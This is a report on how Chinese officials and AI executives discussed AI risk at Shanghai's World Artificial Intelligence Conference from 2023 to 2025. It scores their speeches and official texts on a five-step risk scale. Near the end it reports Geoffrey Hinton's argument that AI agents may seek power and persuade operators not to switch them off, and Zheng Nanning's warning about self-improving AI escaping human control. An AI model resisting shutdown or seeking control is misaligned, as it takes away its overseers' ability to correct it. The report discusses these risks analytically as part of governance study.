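# What Chinese company leaders said about AI risk at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2023–2025

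## The conference and the question it raises

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is China's main annual event on artificial intelligence. Held in Shanghai every year since 2018, it combines speeches, a trade exhibition, competitions and matchmaking between companies and investors. In 2024 it took on a second title, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Its organisers used it to release the Shanghai Declaration that year and the Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025, both official texts on how countries should govern AI. Heads of Chinese AI companies also speak at the conference, which their regulators help to host.

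Executives anywhere have a commercial reason to say little about the dangers of their products, and Chinese executives also have reason to stay close to the official line. When officials began to give AI safety a prominent place at WAIC, company leaders may have taken this as permission to discuss more serious risks in public than they otherwise would have. This idea, the permission claim, can be tested against the 2023 to 2025 conferences because official attention to AI safety rose sharply during those years.

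### From industrial policy to diplomacy

WAIC grew out of national industrial policy. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) traces it to the central government's 2017 AI development plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Shanghai followed with its own measures, and in its 2019–2021 action plan it gave the conference the job of gathering "global innovation resources" for the city.

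The central government was involved from the start. TechNode's *Shanghai announces AI World 2018* (2018) lists the hosts as the National Development and Reform Commission (the central planning agency), the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the national academies of science and of engineering, and the city government, with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Official talk of risk at WAIC dates from the first opening, to which Xi Jinping sent a letter that, as Thome recounts, called AI an opportunity that would also bring "new issues" in law, security, employment, ethics and governance. Li Qiang, then the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, gave the opening speech that year and, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, presented AI as a strategic priority for the city's economy. He opened the conference again six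 years later, as premier.

Most figures in the table below come from the city's briefings before each edition: the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) and the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024 and 2025). The guest counts for 2024 and 2025 come from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *World AI conference in Shanghai breaks records* (2024) and Yuan's *World-class platform for AI cooperation and exchange* (2025). Officials counted guests differently each year, so the guest row gives only a rough sense of scale.

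| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum dates | 6–8 July | 4–6 July | 26–28 July |
| Title | World Artificial Intelligence Conference | The same, with "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" added | As in 2024 |
| Theme | Intelligent Connectivity, Generating Future | Governing AI for Good and for All | Global Solidarity in the AI Era |
| Central bodies hosting with the city | 7 | 8 | 9 |
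| Leading sessions after the opening | Technological innovation; industrial development | Global governance; industrial development; scientific frontiers | Main forum; scientific frontiers; development and safety |
| Exhibition | 50,000 m², over 400 exhibitors | Over 52,000 m², over 500 companies | Over 70,000 m², over 800 companies |
| Guests | Over 1,400 confirmed | 1,300 leaders, exhibitors and delegations | Over 1,572 |
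| Most senior official | Chen Jining, Shanghai Party secretary | Premier Li Qiang | Premier Li Qiang |

The central government's visible role in the conference grew most between 2023 and 2024. City and district officials gave the 2023 briefing with the chairman of the company that runs the exhibition. A year later, the foreign and industry ministries each sent a representative, and the foreign ministry had joined the hosts. The highest official named at the 2023 opening in *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (He, 2023) is Chen Jining, a Politburo member who attended as the local host because he is Shanghai's Party secretary. *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage at 2024 WAIC* (Gong, 2024) reports that the premier opened the 2024 conference and called on countries to build consensus on AI. No official of that rank had come before, according to *Special Edition*, a review of the 2025 conference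 by Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China and runs its own WAIC forum.

Much less changed from 2024 to 2025. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, against 15 the year before, and found the premier's main messages very similar. The main events did change. The city used the formula "1+1+2+10+N" for both the 2023 and 2025 editions, but the second "1" stood for a closing ceremony in 2023 and for the diplomatic meeting on governance in 2025. A plenary on development and safety also replaced the one on industrial development, and was the first leading WAIC session with safety in its name.

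Xi himself attended for the first time in July 2026, which makes that edition a useful later check.

### Who invites speakers, and which stage matters

WAIC sessions have three ranks. The main forum ranks highest. It has the backing of several ministries and directly follows the opening ceremony, and Concordia AI treats it as practically part of that ceremony. The second rank is the plenaries, a handful of large themed sessions where vice ministers and vice mayors speak. Ministries, universities, institutes and companies run the third rank, which consists of a hundred or more sub-forums.

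The main stage and the side sessions differ in audience as well as in politics. World AI Conference (2021) ranks the opening ceremony first among that year's ten most popular sessions, with about 73 million online views. The second session had about 7.6 million, and the tenth had under a million. A chief executive who warns of disaster from the main stage takes a larger political risk than one who does so in a side session.

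Several bodies issue invitations. The premier promoted the 2024 edition at Davos that January and invited experts from around the world. The foreign ministry's spokesman said China had invited representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations to the 2025 edition (Xinhua, *China has invited high-level representatives from over 40 countries, intl' organizations*, 2025). Sub-forums have their own hosts, but the WAIC organising committee is also involved. *Tongji University organizes the AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents* (Huang, 2021) reports that the committee's office hosted a forum the university organised in 2021. The Chinese Academy of Sciences lists the same office as the "guiding unit" of a 2026 forum on materials science.

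Company events follow this pattern too. SenseTime, one of China's older AI companies, organised a session on large models in July 2025, and its *Forum Introduction* sets out the agenda. The AI committee of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, an official business federation, hosted the session, and the WAIC organising committee gave "guidance". A deputy mayor spoke first. Xu Li, SenseTime's chief executive, also held the rotating chair of the host committee, so the company and the official host were not clearly separate.

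What "guidance" means in practice is unclear. Neither the city nor the organising committee appears to have published a rule on who approves speakers or whether anyone reads speeches in advance. WAIC is state-hosted in the sense that government bodies run it and speakers appear at their invitation or with their consent, but that doesn't show that officials vet every sentence.

### The permission claim and its rivals

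The permission claim is about what company leaders would have said otherwise, which nobody can observe directly. But two of its implications can be checked against the record. First, company leaders should discuss graver risks at WAIC as official attention grows. Given the pattern above, the risks they raise should become much graver in 2024 and slightly graver still in 2025. Second, the same people should discuss graver risks at WAIC than they do in interviews, at company events or on stages abroad. It would count against the claim if remarks stayed flat across the three editions, or if a founder talked about catastrophe on a podcast and about product quality in Shanghai.

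The claim isn't obviously true, since sharing a stage with the premier could just as well make a speaker more careful.

Bold remarks at WAIC could also have other explanations. One is that the organisers ask scientists to discuss risk and executives to present products. The conference as a whole would then include more alarm about risk each year, even if company leaders' remarks changed little. SenseTime's 2025 agenda is consistent with this. It is full of launches and signing ceremonies, no session title mentions safety or risk, and the chairman of the company's AI ethics committee is listed only as signing an agreement with an Indonesian delegation. However, session titles are weak evidence of what speakers said.

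The choice of speakers could produce the same headlines even if no executive had changed their views or become more willing to voice them. Organisers who want a session on safety can invite executives who already worry about it. The average remark would then become graver, even though each speaker would already have said similar things elsewhere. Comparing yearly averages can therefore mislead badly, which is why it matters to compare the same person's remarks across years.

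The third rival explanation is that people who build AI systems became more worried as the systems improved, or more convinced that the worry was worth airing. AI models improved a great deal between the 2023 and 2025 conferences. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Thome calls a breakthrough. If this explanation is right, company leaders' remarks should have changed at about the same time at every event, whoever hosted it.

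These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence would favour permission over the other three if the same leader, in the same job, named more serious risks at WAIC after 2023 but not elsewhere. Some doubt would remain even then, because the organisers might have asked the leader to talk about governance, and assigning a topic is a little different from lifting a restraint.

### A scale for remarks about risk

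To compare remarks across years and stages, this reference gives each one a risk level on a five-step scale, based on the most serious danger the speaker treats as real. The scale is this reference's own, and no government, company or research group uses it. The example remarks are invented.

- **0, no risk named.** "Our new model drafts a marketing plan in ten seconds."
- **1, product faults.** "It still makes up court cases, so a lawyer has to check every answer."
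- **2, ordinary misuse, privacy, ethics and compliance.** "Fraudsters can copy a customer's voice, which is why we label synthetic audio."
- **3, severe misuse, such as weapons or major cyberattacks.** "Without safeguards, a model like ours could help someone build a chemical weapon."
- **4, loss of control or catastrophe.** "A system that improves itself could slip out of our hands, and we might be unable to stop it."

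The steps only give an order, so a 4 is not twice a 2. A high score doesn't show that the speaker was sincere or right. A speaker who mentions catastrophe only to dismiss it does not score 4.

Loss of control (失控) means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. It is easy to confuse with controllability (可控), a stock term of Chinese AI policy that can refer to human control over AI but also to political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. An executive who calls only for "safe and controllable" AI therefore stays at step 2, unless the context makes clear that the executive fears losing control of the system. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a system able to do most intellectual work at human level or above, though speakers define it differently. A prediction that AGI is near scores 0 unless the speaker links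 it to some danger.

Vague remarks are the hardest to score. In 2018 Jack Ma, then chairman of Alibaba, told the opening audience that people felt hope and worry about the new technology. He named no harm, so the remark scores 0. Speaking by video at the 2023 opening, Elon Musk saw "some chance of a negative future" with AI (quoted in He). Given Musk's other statements, that sounds like step 4, but the words alone could describe much milder outcomes.

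In this report, a company leader is a founder, chair, chief executive or other senior executive in post, as Ma and Musk were. Former executives and the heads of state laboratories also speak at WAIC, often about safety, but they have different things to lose, so the comparison treats them separately.

### What the record leaves out

The evidence is patchy, even for the premier's 2025 speech, whose full text is unpublished. Concordia AI, whose staff attended, reports that he covered some subjects in more depth than the official summary does. Company leaders' speeches often survive only in press reports or edited transcripts. The text of Ma's 2018 speech, for instance, circulates in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, which is, according to its title, a tidied compilation of selected speakers' remarks, and readers cannot tell what the tidying removed.

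Journalists also select what to report, and the organisers help them do it. The World AI Conference's call for press registration, *2025世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议记者报名通道开启!* (2025), required Chinese reporters to hold a national press card and foreign reporters to hold a resident press card or journalist's visa. It promised registered reporters conference documents, news material and contacts for interviews. Limited space narrows the selection further. Gong's article on the 2024 edition gives the views of only one Chinese company executive, from an event with hundreds of planned forums. A reporter who has one paragraph for a robot maker's speech will probably describe the robot rather than any remarks about risk.

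Translation also introduces errors. The English version of SenseTime's agenda reads like machine output. It calls the company StepFun "Step Star" and lists a talk by Xu Li called "SenseTime releases new products every day", which is probably a literal rendering of the Chinese name of SenseTime's model series. These mistakes are harmless, but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, and a translator has to pick one, which can move a remark up or down the scale. The city's English text for 2025 lists a plenary on "development security", while Concordia AI calls the same session "Development and Safety".

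The most prominent sessions are better documented. A full video exists of the 2025 plenary on development and safety, while many sub-forums have left little beyond an agenda. Filming a session does not guarantee a public record of it. *2026 世界人工智能大会公开招标文件* (2026), the Xuhui District New Industrialization Promotion Office's tender for running one of the conference's venues, calls for the contractor to film 30 forums and then sort, trim and edit the footage. The surviving evidence therefore comes disproportionately from sessions with senior officials present. This makes it harder to test whether officials' attention changes what people say, because the lower-profile sessions would make the best comparison.

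Press coverage may omit what a leader said about AI risk. A good transcript can establish that a leader named a grave risk, but a low score usually means only that no available account reports such a remark. The scores are therefore minimums, and an apparent rise from one year to the next may partly reflect better coverage of the later conference.

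## What officials said and published at the conference

Official speeches and texts were company leaders' best guide to what they could safely say about AI risk at WAIC. In 2023 officials talked about industrial policy, and by 2024 they had moved on to misuse by criminals and terrorists. The 2025 text had more practical detail on safety but named milder dangers, so the published wording did not grow steadily more serious as more senior officials attended. Loss of control first appeared in Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026.

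### Industry first, then a diplomatic initiative

At the 2023 opening, officials spoke mostly about industry. Xu Xiaolan, a vice minister of industry and information technology, put the core AI industry at 500 billion yuan and more than 4,300 companies, according to Wang (2023), in *龙头企业集体亮相 AI创新成果百花齐放*. Xu said the ministry would next combine AI with the rest of the economy and build a full supply chain from chips to large models. The Shanghai Information Office's *AIGC and robots take spotlight as WAIC 2023 opens in Shanghai* (2023) describes the session similarly, with talk of language models, robots and self-driving cars. Neither account reports an official naming a risk, so the officials' remarks score 0 on the five-step scale. Both accounts are short, though, and Wang was writing for a financial newspaper, which might well have left out a sentence on ethics.

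Xi raised the subject to a much higher official level three months later, when he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in his keynote at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent it to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). The Initiative has no direct connection to WAIC, but it came before both of the conference's own texts and uses stronger language on human control than they do.

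The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers sovereignty, equal access to AI, risk testing, privacy, bias and ethics, among other subjects. It refers to "unpredictable risks" and says that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity". It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, urges prudence in military uses, and calls on governments to stop terrorists, extremist forces and international crime groups from misusing AI. In one sentence, it asks developers ("R&D entities") to make AI more explainable and predictable and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

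The passage on terrorists puts the Initiative at step 3, though that score is slightly generous because the drafters named no weapon or type of attack. The sentence on human control doesn't raise it to step 4, because it sets a duty without suggesting how control might fail. But it is much more specific than the stock word "controllable", because it specifies that humans must do the controlling and that developers are responsible for it. So from October 2023, a Chinese founder could say in public that developers must keep AI under human control, and would only be repeating a text that Xi had launched.

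### The Shanghai Declaration of 2024

The 2024 WAIC was the first with a sitting premier on stage, and it produced the conference's first governance declaration of the 2023–2025 period. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) has five parts, on development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being. It repeatedly uses phrases such as "we agree" and "we resolve" but lists no signatories, so it is hard to tell who was making the commitments.

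The Declaration opens by describing the challenges of AI as "unprecedented", especially in safety and ethics. Its section on safety begins with data security and privacy, which it singles out as the main concern. On regulation, it calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and encourages governments to set up ethical review and a testing system based on levels of risk. It also proposes using AI to prevent AI risks, "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision". That phrase is the closest the Declaration comes to the Initiative's sentence on human control, but it is weaker because it concerns AI used for governance and puts no duty on AI developers in general.

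The remaining paragraphs on safety cover misuse: hacking, malware, disinformation, the manipulation of public opinion, the theft of personal data, and the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals for "illegal activities". The terrorism clause is the most serious passage, and the Declaration scores a 3 because of it, on the same generous reading as before. Elsewhere, the Declaration mentions job losses and discriminatory training data.

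The Declaration does not mention loss of control, AI that deceives its developers or improves itself, or chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also leaves out the Initiative's sentence on military AI and proposes no level of danger at which a developer should stop.

The Declaration's demands on companies were light. It encouraged "self-discipline norms for the industry", called for stronger accountability for the use of AI, and invited enterprises, among others, to play their "due roles" in governance. A company leader could comply with this by talking about privacy, labelling and responsible use, which is step 2 on the scale. The Declaration made safety a respectable subject for a WAIC speech, but it gave executives no official wording for anything worse than crime and terrorism.

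### The Action Plan of 2025

A year later the conference released a more practical document, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in English. Only the tenth of its 13 points is mainly about safety, but several others include measures related to safety.

The tenth point begins by calling for timely risk assessment and matching countermeasures. It also calls for a system for testing AI, different rules for different levels of risk, and emergency plans. It proposes more spending on research and better interpretability, the ability to work out why a model produces a given output. AI services would also be made traceable, so that investigators can follow misuse back to its source. The fifth point calls for a compliance system and "technical safety guidelines" for communities that develop open-source software. This mattered particularly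 to Chinese companies, because many of them release their models openly.

The meaning of two of the more ambitious measures depends on the translation. In the ministry's English version, countries should share "information" as part of their response to AI threats, while the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) translates this as "threat information sharing". The second phrase sounds more like the established cybersecurity practice of organisations warning one another about attacks. The official English also refers to "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", which could let one country accept another's test results. Geopolitechs translates this as mutual recognition of the testing platforms themselves. In both versions, this measure appears in the point on helping developing countries build AI capacity rather than the point on safety.

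The plan is detailed, but it names milder dangers than the Declaration. Its introduction mentions "unprecedented risks and challenges", but the specific harms it lists are bias, privacy breaches, weak data security, and "misuse and abuse". Unlike the Declaration, it doesn't mention terrorists, organised criminals, human decision-making or human control, though it keeps the word "controllability". The plan therefore scores 2.

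Company leaders would have found less official language about catastrophe than the year before, but the Action Plan's low score doesn't make it the weaker safety document. Testing and interpretability research would also be useful against severe risks, and emergency planning makes little sense without some fear of an emergency.

The plan's authority was also uncertain. Concordia AI noted that it was issued under the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no public document identified a body to carry it out. Companies appear in the plan mainly as partners in dialogue. It emphasizes industry's role in writing technical standards, including for security, and encourages firms from different countries to cooperate on ethics and safety "in specific domains and scenarios". It sets no deadlines or penalties, so a company could ignore it without breaking any rule.

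By 2026, ministries were putting their names to such documents. The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments jointly issued that year's plan for international AI cooperation, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A separate plan on AI ethics came out under the guidance of the industry ministry, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).

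### Li Qiang's two speeches

In January 2024, before he spoke at WAIC as premier, Li Qiang said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that people must control machines and that machines must not control people, according to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). He stated this as a principle, not a forecast, but he mentioned the prospect of machines in charge, if only to reject it. That comes closer to step 4 than anything in the official summaries of his two Shanghai speeches.

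Neither the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary of the first speech, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), nor China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) mentions humans controlling machines. The ministry's summary lists new challenges in "law, security, employment and moral ethics", nearly the same list as Xi's letter to the first WAIC in 2018. Li made three proposals, on cooperation in innovation, on inclusive development, and on governance that keeps AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". According to China Daily, the UN General Assembly had unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity three days before the speech, with more than 140 co-sponsors. Li's speech continued China's campaign on the issue.

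The theme of human control returned in July 2025. According to the official summary that Geopolitechs translated, Li said that AI's risks had drawn widespread attention and that however the technology evolves, it should be "harnessed and controlled by humanity". His proposals now began with access for poorer countries, but governance again came last. The change from "controllable" in 2024 to "controlled by humanity" in 2025 is real but small. Both speeches score 2 because Li does not describe a danger beyond ordinary policy concerns in either summary.

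These summaries are incomplete. For example, Reuters (2025) reported that Li called AI governance fragmented, but the translated summary omits this remark. The roughly 1,000 people in the hall, including representatives of AI companies, heard more of Li's message than anyone who read about it later.

Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) led with Li's warning about security risks, while Cao's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) led with Li's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation.

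That proposal was the main new element of the 2025 speech. Shanghai was the tentative choice for the headquarters, according to the website of a Chinese trade promotion body (CCPIT, 2025). Concordia AI summarised the organisation's three announced goals as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. At a ministerial meeting with similar priorities at the same conference, the science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and unequal access as major challenges of AI. In much of this diplomacy, officials worried most that poorer countries, and China itself, would lose access to the technology.

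The proposal went ahead quickly. *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that on 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to found the organisation. The state had carried out the policy Li announced, but no known body was responsible for carrying out the Action Plan released the same day as his speech. Company leaders therefore had good reason to take the cooperation message more seriously than the safety measures.

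### Xi names loss of control

Xi gave the keynote himself the day after the signing. The full text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), has four main proposals, the second of which is about risk. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always be under human control. He asked governments to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, apparently meaning dangers within the technology and dangers that follow from its use. In the same passage, he objected to countries stretching the idea of national security to cover AI.

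The phrase that attracted the most attention comes near the end, where Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The sentence is a little more urgent in Xinhua's Chinese text, where the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve these measures. Judging by its wording, the speech is the first official text here to reach step 4.

| Date | Speech or text | Gravest danger named | Risk level |
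|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Xu Xiaolan at the WAIC opening | None reported | 0 |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Misuse by terrorists and organised crime | 3 |
| July 2024 | Li Qiang at WAIC | Problems of law, security, employment and ethics | 2 |
| July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | Misuse by terrorists and organised crime | 3 |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang at WAIC | Unspecified risks; AI should stay under human control | 2 |
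| July 2025 | Action Plan | Misuse, bias and breaches of data security | 2 |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping at WAIC | Loss of control | 4 |

A stricter reader could give the two passages on terrorism a 2, since neither mentions weapons or attacks. With either score, the published official language does not become graver between 2024 and 2025, so if company leaders' remarks did, the wording of official texts would not explain it well.

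Xi may not have meant the same thing by loss of control as AI safety researchers do. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, asked a group of specialists about the speech for *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, and their interpretations differ in emphasis and partly in substance.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin, considered the phrase new and important. Xi had spoken about loss of control at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but he was discussing future technologies in general. The WAIC speech was his first known use of the term for AI specifically. But Arcesati doubted that China's leaders share the worry about alignment, which is that AI systems may have goals that differ from their makers'. She thought an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, suggested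 a broader idea of human control that includes protecting human judgement and power in a world full of AI. However, she thought the word "inherent" might hint at concern about flaws in the models themselves.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was more inclined to see a change of position. She wrote that Chinese leaders used to mention safety in passing or at the end of their remarks, and that Xi had now given it a prominent place. The order of topics in the speeches supports her view, since Li left governance until last in both years and Xi put risk second of four. She attributed the change to Chinese models coming close to the best in the world, which makes severe risks seem less remote and means that China must address them if it wants to claim global leadership. She left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic and whether action would follow, and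 noted that China still requires little of the developers of general-purpose models.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, read the speech mostly as a sign of coming regulation. She expected stricter limits on what companies can release and more testing beforehand, though Xi also repeated his support for open-source AI.

Arcesati seems right to be cautious about what Xi believes, because one undefined phrase near the end of a speech isn't enough to show that he has a theory of runaway AI. Lu and Schaefer are a better guide to how a company would react. Even without knowing what Xi privately fears, a chief executive can see that the subject has become more important and that new rules may follow.

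### How companies read the signal

Chinese official texts on AI reuse much of the same wording. "Safe, reliable and controllable", sometimes with "fair" added, appears with small variations in the Initiative, the Declaration, Li's 2024 speech and the Action Plan. Xi used the phrase again in 2026, when the official English version was "safe, secure and controllable". Experienced readers therefore look for what has changed. Arcesati noticed a new term, and Lu noticed that an old subject came earlier in the speech than before. An executive can safely repeat "controllable" whichever of its several meanings officials intend, but doing only that tells the audience very little about AI risk.

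At the 2026 conference, officials and academics spoke in a separate building across the street from the crowded exhibition hall, according to Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America. They used careful language about broad aims and policy, which companies, in her account, "will interpret and may benefit from aligning with". The smaller sessions discussed more specific questions, such as whether AI agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers. Her account fits the permission claim, but it is one visitor's observation of a conference held after the 2023–2025 period. Sacks did not report asking executives how they decide what to say, and she gave no example of a company that changed its message.

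If companies followed the official line, that could also weaken the permission claim. A company that kept closely to the official texts of 2024 and 2025 would talk about privacy, testing, traceable services and AI for developing countries. It might present a safety tool or join one of the voluntary pledges that a state institute was collecting. Its leaders would discuss safety more often but name no risk graver than misuse. The claim holds only if executives read the texts more loosely, as a sign that officials welcomed safety as a subject and would tolerate remarks that went further than the officials' own.

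Officials also encouraged companies to keep focusing on their products. The Declaration begins with development, and most of the Action Plan's points are about infrastructure, data, applications and cooperation. After both of his opening speeches, Premier Li toured the exhibition, where companies were showing their latest products, and talked with the heads of companies and research institutes.

These texts are good evidence of what a company leader could say without political risk, because an executive was unlikely to get into trouble for repeating a phrase that Xi or Li had used in public. The texts are much weaker evidence of what a company leader could not say. The Action Plan did not mention weapons or loss of control, but on the day it came out, a senior scientist warned the main forum that AI could escape human control, and the head of a government-affiliated institute raised chemical,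 biological and nuclear misuse at the plenary on safety. Neither ran a company, however, and an executive may not have felt free to do the same.

The texts also don't show why a particular executive spoke. A founder who called for human control of AI at WAIC in 2024 might have done so because the Initiative made it politically safe, or might have been saying the same thing for years.

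## Who was given the subject of catastrophic risk

In 2024 and 2025, speakers on WAIC's most prominent stages warned that people could lose control of AI or use it to build weapons. Nearly all of them were scientists, heads of state institutes or former executives. In the available accounts of the safety and governance sessions, no serving leader of a Chinese AI company raises either danger. Organisers may ask scientists to talk about risk and executives to talk about products, but the executives may also have had their own reasons for avoiding these dangers in their talks.

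### Counting the sessions

Concordia AI's nearly identical counts for 2024 and 2025 suggest that safety and governance kept about the same share of the programme, at most a sixth of the smaller forums. But the count depends on the definition. Concordia AI counted 15 forums in 2024, while China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) lists 10 on global AI governance and international collaboration. Given that gap, a difference of one forum between the two years means very little. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2023, and too little of that year's programme is public to reconstruct one.

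The titles of the leading sessions changed more, with governance reaching the top of the programme in 2024 and safety in 2025. But speakers at a session on science can spend much of it on safety, and counting sessions gives a small workshop the same weight as a plenary. Guest lists also don't show whether an executive missing from a safety panel turned down an invitation or never received one.

### The first plenary on safety

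The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised the 2025 plenary. Leading Chinese institutions had launched this coalition at the French AI Action Summit that February (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025) and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. A month before WAIC, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote in a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that how CnAISDA handled domestic challenges and geopolitical tensions would shape discussion, in China and abroad, of the risks from the most advanced systems.

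The plenary was the coalition's first major public event since its launch. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, told the audience that several institutions had founded the coalition "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before.

The advance publicity was mild. CGTN's *Live* (2025), the state broadcaster's announcement, gave the theme as "AI Development and Security" and asked how to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", the usual official phrase. The gravest new warning came from Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute that evaluates AI models and helps write technical standards. Yu called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced systems in chemical, biological, radiological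 and nuclear weapons. This warning is a clear step 3 and much more specific than the Shanghai Declaration's clauses on terrorism.

The warning matters more to companies because Yu heads CAICT, which also collects their voluntary safety commitments. An executive who repeated the warning would have been agreeing with someone whose institute the industry deals with regularly. But Yu spoke on the first day of the conference, when most company leaders had presumably already prepared their speeches, so any effect on them would have come after July 2025.

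The other experts at the plenary included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the Tsinghua University scholars Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Concordia AI reports that people from industry also took part, but none of the notable participants it lists ran an AI company.

### Hinton's argument

The organisers knew they were inviting speakers concerned about AI safety. *Who they are* (2025), the Shanghai Municipal Government's guide to the guests, lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell as president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

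Geoffrey Hinton gave the first keynote of the 2025 main forum, apparently on his first visit to China. According to *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025), he began by explaining how language models work. A model represents each word as a set of numerical features and adjusts them until the words fit together, a little like Lego bricks that can change shape. Hinton thinks people understand sentences in much the same way.

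Hinton's case for worry starts from a difference between digital models and people. A model's knowledge consists of numbers that engineers can copy exactly from one machine to another, so many copies can learn different things at once and pool the results. People share what they know much more slowly, through language. This gives machines a large advantage, and Hinton expects them to become more intelligent than people.

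He then considered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent has to break its task into smaller goals, and two of these, staying in operation and gaining more control, help with almost any task. So an agent could seek power even if nobody had designed it to. Switching it off might not work, because a system much cleverer than its operators could persuade them to leave it on.

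Hinton compared this situation to keeping a tiger cub. China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025) reports that he said the cub is like a cute pet but can easily become dangerous when it grows up. The owner can either get rid of it or make sure it never wants to kill anyone. Hinton thought people would find AI too useful to give up, which leaves only the second option.

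He proposed an international community of national AI safety institutes that would work out how to train AI not to want to take control. He thought countries would cooperate on this because no government wants to lose power to a machine, though he didn't expect them to cooperate against every dangerous use of AI. They could also share what they learned without giving away their best technology. He said the techniques for making AI benevolent "may be moderately independent" of those that make it smarter.

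That last step is the weakest, as Hinton's own hedge suggests. Some methods that make models better behaved also make them more useful, and a government might not want to share those with a rival. The speech as a whole is clearly step 4. It also suited the hosts, because it ended by calling for international cooperation, as Premier Li Qiang had at the opening, and it didn't depend on anyone giving up AI.

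Hinton also met officials privately. Two days before the opening, he, Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen spoke of steering AI in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction" and that the visitors praised the city's progress, but it does not report anyone naming a danger. During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. According to the official summary of that meeting, he said that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control", a statement that scores 2.

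Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised issues such as loss of control with these officials. If he did, the summaries left out enough that a step 4 speaker scored a 0 and a 2 within a few days. An executive's low score could easily have the same cause if it is based on a similar summary.

### Chinese scientists and a state laboratory

Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, had also raised existential risk at the 2024 conference's opening-day plenary, a year before Hinton's speech. Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) report in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* that he described three risks, which were a great increase in the internet's existing data problems, unemployment that disrupts society, and a threat to human survival. He said scientists care more about the data problems and the threat to survival. That comes close to describing a division of labour, although Yao was explaining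 his own priorities, not the organisers' plans. Raj Reddy, another Turing Award winner on the panel, talked instead about making people more productive.

A more surprising warning came from Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. He had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 but, according to Concordia AI, had never spoken publicly about the safety of the most advanced systems. At the main forum that July, he said that AI was beginning to improve itself. He argued that once it controls its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies and countries that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight.

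All this took up one slide of Zheng's talk. Song and Chen's newspaper article covers his four stages in the history of AI but leaves out the warning, so someone who read only the article would score him 0.

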